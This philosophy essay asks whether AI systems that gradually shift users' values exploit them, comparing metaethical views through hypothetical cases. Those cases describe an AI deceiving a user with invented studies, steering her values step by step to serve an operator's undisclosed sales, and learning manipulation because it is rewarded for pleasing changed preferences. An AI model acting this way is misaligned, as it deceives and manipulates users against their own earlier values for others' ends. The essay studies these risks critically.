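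Philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose as a basic condition that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her most central commitments and values, which they call her "practical identity", using Korsgaard's term. If many small, unnoticed changes accumulate, she may end up with values that are alien to her.

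Suppose Marta, a teacher, uses an AI to draft comments on her pupils' essays, and the drafts consistently praise tidy, confident arguments. After two years, she gives low marks to the hesitant, exploratory essays she used to enjoy most, without noticing the change. She still believes she teaches children to think for themselves. If she reread essays she had marked before using the AI, she might be dismayed by how her marking had changed.

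In a 2025 commentary, Aboodi objected that such shifts are a problem only if they result from manipulation. He also argued that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is specific to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultures. This second objection would weaken the original article's warning that people from other cultures are especially at risk because language models tend to reflect American values.

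Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) replied in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that unnoticed value changes can alienate people from their practical identity. They argued that this alienation is a problem in itself, beyond manipulation, and that designers of AI systems have to take it into account.

Aboodi's claim is plausible as an account of exploitation, which requires an agent with an end, but it seems too narrow as an account of corrupted value change. Nobody tried to change what Marta values, so if only manipulation matters, there is nothing to complain about. Aboodi has a point, because she might have changed in exactly the same way by sharing an office with a colleague who liked tidy essays, and few people would say that the colleague had wronged her. But a change can be defective even when nobody has wronged anyone. Marta has drifted away from something central to her without deciding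 to, and she has reason to want to know about it whether the cause was a company, a colleague or chance.

Much also depends on what counts as manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when algorithms select what people see. On those accounts, Aboodi's position would leave much AI influence beyond criticism. But Buijsman and colleagues mention that Michael Klenk explains manipulation in terms of the manipulator's carelessness. If a company that never checks which values its system spreads counts as manipulative, Aboodi could condemn what happened to Marta, and the two sides would disagree about much less.

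An anti-realist can answer the objection about culture without claiming that everyone ought to prize authenticity. Someone whose life centers on his village's customs may not care whether his values are his own in Marta's sense, but he cares about keeping those customs and would object to an influence that weakened his attachment to them without his noticing. His complaint, like Marta's, rests on his own central values. This version of the standard no longer implies that inauthenticity is bad for everyone, and it no longer applies to someone who doesn't mind how his values change.

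The awareness condition is hard to make precise. Marta could become aware of the change if somebody showed her the old essays. If that possibility is enough, almost every change in values meets the condition. But if she must be likely to notice the change in ordinary life, many of the changes that come with growing up don't meet it. For example, few people notice themselves acquiring their parents' attitudes to money.

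Buijsman and colleagues use practical identity as the internal standard, but it too can change. After a few more years, Marta may think of herself as someone who prepares children for jobs in which clarity counts. Her marking would then fit her practical identity. Buijsman and colleagues recognize this danger. They think that manipulating people's values over a long period is worse than manipulating a single action, because it is harder to detect and repair. They also ask how anyone could tell which values are authentic once such manipulation has happened on a large scale.

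Their remedy for lost authenticity is to design systems with friction that makes people stop and think. Marta's software could have her mark an essay without help every few weeks, then show her how she had marked a similar one in the past. This would work as long as she still recognized her old marks as her own judgment. If she had come to see them as a sentimental beginner's mistakes, she might welcome the comparison as evidence that she had improved.

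### An advisor that argues with its user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisors meant to help people live better by their own standards. A generic advisor would give everyone the same advice, whether Calvinist or utilitarian. A personalized one would build one model of the person its user is and another of the person she wants to be, and try to narrow the gap between them.

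In one of Lang's examples, a lapsed vegetarian asks an advisor whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor reminds the user of their wish to give up meat, and the user replies that this is not who they are. The advisor may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the old value and be making excuses, which philosophers would call akrasia (acting against one's better judgment). An advisor that always insists on the user's original values will obstruct real changes, but one that accepts whatever the user says today will encourage excuses. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

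Lang proposes that advisor and user reason together. Each must be able to give reasons, and the advisor should expect a value to persist unless something has changed. If the user announces a sudden, important and poorly motivated change, the advisor asks for a fuller explanation than it would for a small change with an obvious cause. The user has to prove only that the new value really is a new value, not that it is a good one. If this remains unclear, the advisor waits before revising its models. Lang expects this process to protect users against "value hijacking", because they take part in every decision about what they value.

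This is a sensible way to deal with an excuse. It works less well for slow change, because Lang sets the lowest burden of proof for small and well-motivated revisions. Suppose an advisor scores Ines's concern for strangers out of 10 and asks for a full explanation whenever the score falls by more than 2 points in a month. If the score falls by 1.5 points a month, it goes from 9 to 0 in six months and the advisor never asks. If the advisor compared each score with the first one, it would ask in the second month, when the total drop reached 3 points. Lang could adopt this rule without freezing anyone's values, since the advisor would only ask for an explanation.

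The evidence that Lang wants the advisor to consult may change along with the value. He suggests that feeling that one has betrayed one's integrity is a sign of akrasia, while feeling estranged from the old value is a sign of a real change in values. As with the guilt of Greif's smoker, this test stops working once an AI has reduced the feeling it relies on.

Lang recognizes that the advisor might influence the values it is supposed to describe. A user who thinks the advisor knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about her values and then change to fit it. He replies that friends, advertisers and politicians already influence people constantly, that an advisor without any influence would be useless, and that designers can make it cautious by default. These points are fair, but the advisor, unlike most friends and advertisers, keeps the record of what someone used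 to value.

Queloz's *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) criticizes the proposal on political grounds. He draws on Judith Shklar, who thought that liberal societies should prioritize preventing the worst evils, and he worries that companies or states could use personalized advisors to manipulate people who have much less power. Requiring both sides to give reasons does not make them equal. When a user and her advisor disagree about what she really values, the advisor can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today is an exception, and she has nothing comparable to answer with.

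Queloz also fears that such advisors would turn injustices into private problems. An underpaid nurse who asks how to become more patient might get good advice about patience and never consider that her hospital needs more staff. He proposes that preventing domination come first, that the public be able to contest the norms these advisors follow, and that some civic burdens not be personalized.

Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that an advisor built as he describes would, once paired with a user, take in information only from that user, which leaves outsiders almost no way to steer it. He treats corporate compliance as a separate matter and admits that it would be hard to verify. As for the 132 occasions, he thinks strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives all told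 someone that her present mood was out of character, she should take them seriously. He agrees with Queloz about preventing domination and, with some reservations, about public contestability, but he thinks an advisor that pushed civic burdens on its user would no longer be personalized.

The comparison with thirty friends is weaker than it looks because the friends know her in different ways and could contradict one another, while the advisor is a single source. Its record also covers only what she valued on those occasions, so she may accept all of it and say that she has since changed her mind. If many of the 132 occasions came after the advisor had begun to influence her, the advisor may have partly caused the pattern. Restricting what the advisor takes in later also does not remove the values it acquired in training, and Lang's own description of language models includes such values.

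The internal standard in Lang's proposal is the user's picture of the person she wants to be, as she and the advisor revise it together. The advisor also needs a theory of how values change, and Lang argues in a footnote that users should not be able to personalize it. Otherwise the advisor could use its theory to approve a new theory that rejects the old one, and thereby lose its authority for approving the change. Fixing the theory keeps the rules for accepting revisions from changing as the user does. But the developers then supply the theory, so the standard is no longer purely internal. Lang suggests telling users which theory their advisor relies on, which at least lets them object before it affects them.

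### Which reward function judges the result

Developers who train an AI usually need something more definite than advice about reasoning together. They often use a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and train the AI to get a high total. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), gave an early formal account of what happens when the reward function represents a person's preferences and the AI can change those preferences.

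In their model, the AI takes an action $a_t$ at each time $t$. The action can affect both the person's situation $s_t$ and her preferences, which the parameter $\theta_t$ represents:

$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This means that the next situation and the next preferences depend, with some element of chance, on the present ones and on what the AI does. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. We can therefore score the same course of events by the preferences the person had at the start, by those she had at each moment, or by those she had at the end, time $H$:

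$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues show that training methods that assume people's preferences never change can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want.

The effect appears even in a small example. Suppose an AI works with Ines for two months. It can support her giving in both months, and she keeps her concern for strangers. Or it can spend the first month steering her away from that concern and the second helping her with the cello. Her original values assign 5 to each month of supported giving, 2 to the month of steering and 1 to the month of cello. The values she would acquire from the steering assign 5 to the month of steering and 10 to the month of cello.

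| Values used to score both months | AI supports her giving | AI steers her |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Those she has in each month | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Those she has at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

An AI that maximizes the first total will support Ines, and one that maximizes either of the others will steer her. In the second row, the AI gets a higher score by changing Ines, without being told to, because the new Ines is easier to please. A developer who trained it on users' satisfaction at each moment would give it the same incentive. The averages that Pettigrew uses have a similar weakness, but he offers them to someone making a decision about her own life, whereas here the AI that maximizes the total can also change the person who judges the outcome.

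Carroll and colleagues discuss whether a shorter planning horizon would help. If the AI considers only the current month, it compares 5 for supporting Ines with 2 for steering her, and it supports her. But this works only because steering is unpleasant at first. If the AI flattered her while steering her, and that month scored 6 by her original values, even an AI with this short horizon would steer her. A short horizon would also prevent the AI from helping with anything whose benefits take longer to appear, such as learning Greek.

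Another possible standard is the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. The AI cannot alter this standard by persuading her, because the standard assumes the AI never acted. However, nobody can observe those preferences, and they might have been worse. For instance, without the AI, a lonely man might have fallen in with people who taught him to hate his neighbours.

A more cautious rule permits an action only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose that without the AI, Ines would go on giving less effectively, for a total of 8 by her original values and 2 by her new ones. Supporting her scores 10 by her original values and, say, 2 by her new ones, so the rule allows it. Steering her scores 3 by her original values, so the rule forbids it, even if she would be delighted afterwards. But the rule would also forbid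 RESCUE, as would the rule that requires a person's approval both before and after a change.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such definitions of good behaviour. They find that each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious, and they doubt there is a straightforward solution. A developer can use the model to see what incentive a definition creates, but not to determine which preferences deserve authority.

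Of the three totals in the table, only the first uses a standard that the AI cannot change, because the AI had no influence on Ines before they met. This protection requires a clear point at which the AI's influence began. A girl who starts talking to an AI at eight may still be using one at thirty. Few people would want her preferences at eight to govern her adult life, but any later starting point would include values that the AI had already helped to form. It would also be hard to say what she would have valued without the AI, especially if her friends and teachers had been talking to the same system.

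## Whether these standards support a charge of exploitation against an AI

Scoring the six months by the values Ines had at the start can show that she did badly out of them. It can't show that the AI exploited her, since a long illness or a persuasive novel could have led to the same score. Exploitation also requires that an agent used a weakness in how she forms values, for an end that was not hers. The new value need not be mistaken, so the AI in RESCUE may have exploited the bigot even though he became a better man.

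So far, only TIDYING involves someone else's purpose. To make the charge as strong as possible, suppose that in every case the operator wanted the change for its own reasons and told nobody. Suppose also that the operator sells the music lessons and language courses that Ines now buys, and that the bigot's posts had been driving customers off its forum.

### What counts as a weakness

Whether a way of forming values has a weakness depends on what somebody wants from it, as it does with a lock. A lock that anyone can open with a hairpin is weak if its owner wants to keep burglars out, but it is a good lock for a bathroom door in a house with small children, because a parent can get in. Ines changes her mind when she hears sensible reasons. She responds more to a single face than to a large number, and what she hears first affects how she interprets the rest. A psychologist could describe all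 of this without calling any of it a weakness. The AI in STEPS relied on her willingness to revise her views, which most people would count among her better qualities.

Descriptions of manipulation often rely on an unstated standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include Irving putting Tonya in an emotional state that makes an act seem "more appropriate than it really is". A realist can take "really" literally, but an anti-realist has to say by whose norms the act is less appropriate than it seems. These could be the norms Ines held before she met the AI, those of whoever makes the charge, or the AI's own.

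The phrase "an end that was not hers" raises a similar question, because Ines now wants the lessons as much as the operator wants to sell them. We have to ask what she wanted before the AI began influencing her. Otherwise, influence thorough enough to change her ends could never count as exploitation. The AI need not have planned anything, since it may have learned to steer people only because satisfied users gave it higher ratings. Carlsmith notes that intention makes a big difference to whether shaping someone's values looks like tyranny, and intention probably also affects how much blame anyone deserves. But the definition can still apply without intention, because a high rating was never one of Ines's ends.

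### Whose norms

Suppose that, before the conversations, Ines thought that no change in her values should depend on her not knowing how someone was causing it. By this norm, her trust in anything that looks like research is a weakness in FALSEHOOD, because the AI could not have used the studies if she had known it invented them. In STEPS, her weakness is that she judges one change at a time. In FACTS, she has no weakness, provided the AI could still have persuaded her after telling her everything about its methods and its operator. An outsider could roughly test this by explaining the AI's method to people much like Ines and seeing whether it still works on them.

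The AI cannot alter what Ines thought before they met, so this basis for the charge holds whatever happens to her later. But not everyone has such norms. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach a child to share. The child might at heart be a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would, on reflection, despise such lessons. Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about this, because a small child is not yet anything very definite at heart. He places the child between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and he thinks adults remain partly clay too. An AI that taught a six-year-old to care above all about owning a certain company's toys would therefore violate no norm of hers, although most people would call this exploitation more readily than anything in Ines's story.

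Her parents could make the charge by their own norms, calling her trust a weakness because it makes her easy to use. But accusers with other norms could do the same. Someone who regards pity as a weakness could say that every appeal for famine relief exploits the people who respond to it. The bigot's old friends could say that the AI exploited his weakness for sad stories.

The trickery account of manipulation, which Werner credits to Robert Noggle in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, judges manipulators by their own norms. On this account, if the AI in FALSEHOOD accepts that people should base their beliefs on good evidence, then it manipulated Ines, because it deliberately made her beliefs worse by that norm.

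An AI with strange enough norms escapes the charge, like any other sincere manipulator. But an AI's developers may have shaped its norms. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* suggests that training an AI to be more aligned with humans can distort its philosophical reasoning, and that it might adopt a strong form of moral anti-realism as a result. If this conjecture is right, an AI might conclude that the only thing that can be wrong with a person's values is that she disapproves of them. It might then treat Ines's approval of each step as all the permission it needs, and on the trickery account it would not be manipulating her.

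The AI's norms are most useful for showing bad faith. If the AI tells users that an honest adviser reveals whom he works for, but conceals its operator's interest from Ines, it violates a standard it professes. An anti-realist of any kind can point this out. But this is only a charge of inconsistency, and the AI could answer it by no longer professing that standard.

### Whether the AI had any reason to refrain

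A subjectivist or constructivist will naturally rely on Ines's earlier norms. He can say that the AI used a weakness she would have disowned and that it wronged her by the standards she held at the time. In STEPS, he can say this even if he cannot call her new value mistaken, because he is judging how she came to hold it.

But on both views an agent's reasons come from the agent's own attitudes or values. Suppose the AI cares only about the operator's revenue and its values fit together perfectly. Then it had no reason to leave Ines alone, just as Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula has no reason to spare his victims. Ines's complaint correctly describes what the AI did to her, but it doesn't identify anything the AI overlooked. (If Korsgaard were right that any agent who acts for reasons must value humanity, an AI that acts for reasons would have to value it too.)

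How much this matters depends on what the charge is for. People who blame someone usually assume that he had a reason to act differently, so it seems odd to blame an AI that had none. But a regulator who wants to stop the practice, or a court that orders the operator to refund Ines, doesn't need to show that the AI made a mistake by its own standards. Those who want to stop the practice can rely on their own values, as Street says we may when we lock up Caligula.

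A constructivist can often say more about the people behind the AI than about the AI itself, and so may well have a stronger charge against the company. Suppose a product manager set the sales target and read the reports. She would be furious if a company did this to her brother, and she teaches her children that it is shameful to trick people who trust them. If these judgments are deeper than her wish to meet the target, she had conclusive reason not to go ahead.

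It is less clear who can bring the charge. The later Ines does not feel wronged, and by her present standards the AI did her a favour. A subjectivist can say that the AI wronged her by one set of standards and helped her by another, but he has no third set to decide between them. If she waives the complaint, he needs a reason to pursue it anyway. Other people's preferences might provide one, since most people would not want any AI to treat them as this one treated her.

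### A standard or only a stance

A quasi-realist need not base her judgment on the values of either the earlier or the later Ines. Hanna, the magistrate who accepts expressivism, can say that the AI acted wrongly, and that its act would be wrong even if it conflicted with nothing the AI valued and the later Ines were delighted. She can also say that the AI had a reason to refrain. To her, this is another moral judgment, not a description of the AI's motives.

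The operator could reply that he and Ines approve of the change, and that Hanna is only expressing her disapproval of it. He could then ask what standard, if any, she is applying beyond her own stance.

Following Blackburn, she can answer that her standard is a moral principle, and that he is wrong to expect a standard outside all moral judgment. Her principle is that nobody should change another person's values for a hidden purpose by a method that depends on that person's not understanding it. She can apply it to cases she has never met, and it can also count against her. If she once raised money for prisoners' families with a series of letters, carefully ordered in a way that would have failed on anyone who saw through it, she has to admit that she did something similar herself. Her disapproval explains her state of mind when she accepts the principle, but she argues for it by pointing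 to what the AI did to Ines.

This seems a good answer to the suggestion that Hanna is only expressing distaste, since people ordinarily apply their standards to themselves and to results they would have liked. But the operator may also have a principle, such as that any change is acceptable if the customer is glad of it afterwards, and he may apply it consistently, even to himself. Hanna will say that his principle is wrong and describe cases that ought to embarrass him, but they may not. If a standard has to settle such disputes, she doesn't have one. Her principle stays the same when Ines changes, which is more than a subjectivist can offer, but Hanna would lose it if an AI also spent six months talking to her.

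RESCUE is awkward for her, because her principle condemns a change she welcomes. A case from Carlsmith may help. A Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart containing a drug. The drug will permanently make him kind, loving and disloyal to Hitler, and he would not consent to this even on reflection. Carlsmith thinks using the dart is permissible, and preferable to bullets. The justification is that the man is about to commit murder; a difference between his values and ours would not be enough. Carlsmith would view the dart very differently if its target were a law-abiding woman who stacked boxes of paperclips in her backyard.

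So the difference between RESCUE and STEPS might lie in what the two people were doing to others. If the bigot was planning to burn down his neighbours' shop, and nothing gentler would have stopped him, Hanna can make an exception to her principle that doesn't apply to Ines, who was not threatening anyone. But if the bigot only grumbled at home, Hanna should say that the AI wronged him, even though she is glad of the result. Similarly, someone may be glad that a stolen diary exposed a crime and still object to the theft. Hanna can draw this distinction without first deciding that decency is better than self-cultivation, though she still needs a moral judgment about which threats justify such a drastic remedy.

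An error theorist rejects the dispute because he thinks no act is wrong and no value is mistaken. He can still report whose aims the AI frustrated and whose it served. The earlier Ines wanted strangers to have a tenth of her income, and now they do not get it. The operator wanted to sell lessons and succeeded, and the later Ines gets what she now wants. He can even agree that the AI exploited her, as long as he says by whose norms her trust counted as a weakness, because the definition does not imply that exploitation is wrong. He may support a law against such methods because he doesn't want anybody to use them on him.

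A report like this could be useful to a regulator, since it covers everything about the case except whether anyone did wrong. But the error theorist would give the same sort of report on RESCUE. The AI frustrated the bigot's aims and served his neighbours', and the error theorist cannot say that either set of aims deserved more respect.

### C. S. Lewis's Conditioners

Hanna objects to the AI and the operator defends it, each on the basis of their own values. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, argued in lectures in 1943 that people who shape others' values without believing in objective values have only impulse to guide them (*The Abolition of Man*, 2015 electronic edition).

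C. S. Lewis thinks "man's conquest of nature" is really a power that some people exercise over others by means of nature. For example, people who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry others or can bomb them. The greatest power of this kind would belong to a generation that could give its descendants whatever minds it chose. Within that generation, a few hundred people, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, might decide what billions of others would value.

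Teachers have always shaped their pupils, but C. S. Lewis thinks they used to hand on a morality that they believed also applied to themselves. He calls this morality the Tao and thinks all civilizations have broadly recognized it. He compares such teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The Conditioners, his name for future people who would decide what values others have, would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

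C. S. Lewis's Conditioners can produce any kind of conscience, so they cannot use conscience to decide which kind to produce. In Lewis's words, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He argues that giving people what most people like, such as food, sex, art and long lives, would not settle the question, because people do not all like the same things. Even if they did, the Conditioners would need a motive for working so hard on other people's behalf. That motive could not be the survival of the species, because whether people should go on caring about posterity is one of the things the Conditioners have to decide.

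The only motives left are mere wants, like the urge to scratch an itch. The Conditioners could prefer one impulse to another only because it felt stronger, and its strength would depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather. Some impulses might be benevolent, but they would prevail only by chance. C. S. Lewis even refuses to say that power would corrupt the Conditioners, because the word "corrupt" implies a doctrine of value. If he is right, an anti-realist cannot accuse the AI of corrupting Ines, and her wish to stop it is only another impulse.

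Carlsmith replies that even if anti-realism had terrible consequences, this would not be evidence that realism is true. If people who shape others' values are tyrants unless there is an objective morality, and there isn't one, then pretending there is does not make the people they shape any freer. But he concedes C. S. Lewis's point that anti-realists have no obvious way to distinguish moral argument from conditioning. They can help someone see what follows from her own values. But when two people disagree about what is worth wanting for its own sake, any attempt by one to persuade the other can look like altering a machine.

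Carlsmith thinks anti-realists can still keep many of the norms they already have. It matters whether a person actively consents to an interaction that may change her values, whether she understands what it involves, and whether she is free to decline. It also matters how her values are changed. Carlsmith is generally happy for people to try to convert him with thought experiments, but very unhappy at the idea of them doing gradient descent on his brain, which is how developers adjust an AI's internal connections during training. He admits that an anti-realist cannot explain the difference by saying that arguments lead to mind-independent moral truths. But realists need these norms too, for example to explain how Christians can believe they know the truth without endorsing inquisitions.

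Carlsmith accepts that we have to be both judge and defendant when we evaluate our own values. Someone who could make herself love cruelty can decide not to, because it would cut her off from the joy and beauty she loves. C. S. Lewis would object that her decision rests on what she loves now. Carlsmith agrees, but sees no confusion in that. Similarly, if we could redefine "dog" to refer to cats from tomorrow, we could still talk sensibly about dogs today.

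Carlsmith also distinguishes creating a new person from altering an existing one. If somebody creates Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who would have cared only about paperclips, the choice violates no earlier values of Bob's, and he can be as free as anyone whose values have some other cause. But if Alice already exists, breaking into her house at night and changing her brain violates the values she already has. Ines is in the existing Alice's position, so this distinction does not excuse the AI. A child who grows up talking to an AI is somewhere between Bob's position and Alice's.

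C. S. Lewis was too quick to conclude that only the strength of an impulse could decide what a Conditioner does. A Conditioner who values fairness can resist a strong urge because it conflicts with most of what she cares about, even if she doesn't believe that fairness is objective. Carlsmith's norms also give sensible results in Ines's case. FACTS satisfies all of them. In STEPS, Ines agreed to every conversation, could have stopped at any time and heard only words, so the objection has to be that she did not understand what she was agreeing to. That objection matches the norm she held beforehand.

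Carlsmith shows only that an anti-realist with decent values can avoid treating people like poultry. He does not show that an AI or a company without such values is mistaken if it treats people that way, and C. S. Lewis could reply that this was his worry. Carlsmith also grants that an objective morality would give those who influence others a kind of authority that is harder for anti-realists to claim.

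Someone could bring the same charge on an AI's behalf. Carlsmith points out that developers continually change the motivations of the systems they train to suit their own purposes, possibly against wishes those systems already have. If people can wrong an AI, this may resemble brainwashing. Anyone who objects to what the AI did to Ines would have to consider whether they also object to what its developers did to the AI.

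### Does anti-realism make the problem look too easy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, worries that anti-realists may underestimate how much could go wrong. He raised this in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had said he would normally describe the problem by saying that society's values will evolve and we have preferences about how. Dai objected that this seems to assume subjectivism or some other anti-realist view. Mathematicians' beliefs will also evolve, but many mathematicians would deny that they merely have preferences about how. They want true beliefs, and their preferences are guesses about how to get them.

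Dai thought Christiano's framing hid some of the difficulty. If there are correct values, an AI might have to help people discover them, which could require solving hard philosophical problems. Under Christiano's framing, it only has to follow people's preferences about how their values change. The framing also makes failure sound less serious, because even if people's values develop in a way they did not want, the world may still end up serving their new values. By that reasoning, Ines's case would not be a complete failure, because she enjoys her cello.

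Christiano did not see why the problem should be easier under anti-realism. His preferences about how his values change are complicated and can depend on where the process ends up, and he could be mistaken about them. If anything, he thought realism would make the problem easier, because people could correct their changing preferences against something fixed. He avoided the word "corruption" because people tend to think that a speaker who uses it wants values to stay as they are, and because it suggests a clearer distinction than anyone can draw.

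Dai accepted that realism might make the problem easier in some ways, and gave the example of a user who asks an AI to help her find her true values by a certain method. Dai said that if anti-realism is true, the AI can only check whether she really wants to use that method. If realism is true, it could also work out whether the method leads to the right values, and warn her if it doesn't. Christiano answered that he had always meant "want" more broadly, as what a person wants in some idealized sense. He thought that helping her get this was pretty similar to helping her do what is good in the realist's sense.

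Dai's criticism works against simple subjectivism, on which the AI would have nothing to warn the user about. It is much weaker against idealizing subjectivism, on which a person can want a method that her better-informed self would reject. But Christiano's answer depends on a satisfactory account of idealization, and subjectivists have had trouble saying which corrections count without circular reasoning. So the problem is at least as hard as Dai says, even if realism is false. An anti-realist also doesn't have to treat Ines's enjoyment as a consolation. She lost nearly everything that mattered by the values she held when she met the AI, and her later contentment makes her less likely to get it back.

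Dai also argued that nobody can yet be certain which metaethical view is correct, so it is risky to describe the problem in a way that assumes one of them. Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, similarly wants people to remain able to notice if some form of realism turns out to be true. An AI that persuaded everyone to stop asking whether realism is true would take away that ability, whether or not it exploited anybody.

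In the discussion of Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said that deliberate corruption of people's values looks to him like a problem of incentives, and asked how Dai would approach it technically. Dai answered that people could work on both the incentives and the technical problem. Two technical approaches seemed promising to him. Developers might build an AI that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or one that consults idealized humans and can reverse corruption after it has happened. Shah relied on cautious overseers to prevent accidental corruption. Dai doubted that caution would be enough, since the AI's questions might themselves change an overseer's values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back such questions until it had helped the overseers develop a theory of value corruption.

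Shah's point about incentives applies to exploitation because exploitation, by definition, serves somebody's end. If the operator could not profit from Ines's new tastes, it would have less reason to produce them, and we can see this without a theory of value. But removing the profit would not help with an AI that has ends of its own.

The first of Dai's approaches may require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can succeed. Dai says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI manipulation may depend on solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades. As a modest substitute, an anti-realist can ask whether an argument would still have moved Ines if Ines had known how the AI expected it to work and why the AI was using it. This test separates FACTS from STEPS fairly well, but it can't show whether the conclusion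 Ines reached in FACTS was right, which Dai would probably call the hard part.

### What could a realist detect?

A realist and an anti-realist investigating Ines's case together could both read the transcripts, the operator's instructions and her diaries, and interview her friends. Both could discover that the studies do not exist, that the AI raised her guilt about free evenings months before it mentioned strangers, and that the operator had set a target for cello lessons. The realist can add that the later Ines's value is false, but it is hard to think of anything in this evidence that the realist would find and the anti-realist would miss.

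To show that Hanna's new value is false, the realist has to consult his own judgment about what people owe to strangers, and Hanna would consult hers. Carlsmith thinks the strongest objection to realism is that it denies us the right sort of access to the moral facts. He adds that similar doubts arise about mathematics and consciousness, so the objection may be less damaging than it looks. But even if people have that access, a realist whose values an AI had changed would consult his new judgments with the same confidence.

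The realist does explain one sign better. RESCUE and STEPS use the same method and lead in opposite directions. A thermometer that shows whatever temperature its maker chooses is unreliable even when it happens to be right, and the realist can say the same about the AI's method. The bigot now has a true belief about his neighbours' worth, but the way he got it gives him no reason to trust it, whatever norms he held about being steered.

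A subjectivist can't say this about basic values, because he thinks there was nothing for the method to be accurate about. A constructivist can say it only if the person's own values include some objection to such methods. Hanna can say it too, since she also speaks of moral truth and thinks a method that can make people callous as easily as kind is a poor way to find it. So realism has an advantage over subjectivism and constructivism in explaining why the sign matters, but someone who holds any of these views can find the sign by comparing the two sets of transcripts.

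### Verdicts on the five cases

The verdicts in this table assume that Ines and the bigot both held the norm against changes that depend on their not knowing how someone is causing them. They also assume that the quasi-realist is Hanna, and that the realist agrees with her that strangers matter and bigotry is wrong. As throughout, "exploited" does not by itself mean "wronged".

| Case | Subjectivism | Constructivism | Quasi-realism | Error theory | Realism |
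|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | Not exploited, because the AI used no weakness by her norms. Her value is mistaken only if fuller acquaintance with strangers' lives would revive her concern. | Not exploited, for the same reason. Her value is mistaken only if it conflicts with deeper values she holds. | Not exploited, but her value is mistaken, because strangers' need is a reason to help. | Not exploited. Strangers lose her money, and no value is mistaken. | Not exploited, but her value is false. |
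| FALSEHOOD | Exploited by her earlier norms. Her value is mistaken if the truth would bring her concern back. | Exploited by her earlier norms. Whatever still rests on the studies is mistaken. | Exploited and wronged, because the AI lied to change her. Her value is mistaken. | Exploited by her earlier norms. The AI deceived her and frustrated her aims, but did no wrong. | Exploited and wronged. Her value is false, and so was the evidence for it. |
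| STEPS | Exploited by her earlier norms. If another order would have led elsewhere, it is indeterminate whether her value is mistaken. | Exploited by her earlier norms. Her value is mistaken only if deeper values that tell against it remain. | Exploited and wronged, whatever she thinks now. Her value is mistaken. | Exploited by her earlier norms. The AI frustrated her earlier aims and serves her later ones. | Exploited and wronged. Her value is false, and the method could have led her anywhere. |
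| TIDYING | Exploited by her earlier norms. Dropping her concern was a mistake only if her informed self would have kept it. | Exploited by her earlier norms. The AI dropped the wrong value if her concern was deeper, and a budget could have kept both. | Exploited and wronged. Greater coherence does not make up for the loss of her concern. | Exploited by her earlier norms. The operator's aim prevailed over one of hers. | Exploited and wronged. She lost a true value, and coherence is no proof of truth. |
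| RESCUE | Exploited by his earlier norms. He improved only if his informed self would have wanted the change. | Exploited by his earlier norms. He improved if decency already followed from his deeper values. | Exploited but improved. The AI wronged him unless he was a serious threat to others and nothing gentler would have worked. | Exploited by his earlier norms. The AI frustrated his aims and served his neighbours'. | Exploited, but his new value is true. The method gives him no reason to trust it. |
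| Did the AI have a reason to refrain from exploiting anyone? | Only if its own attitudes, perhaps idealized, supplied one. | Only if one followed from its own values. | Yes, in Hanna's moral judgment. | No moral reason, since there are none. | Yes, on most versions, whatever the AI valued. |
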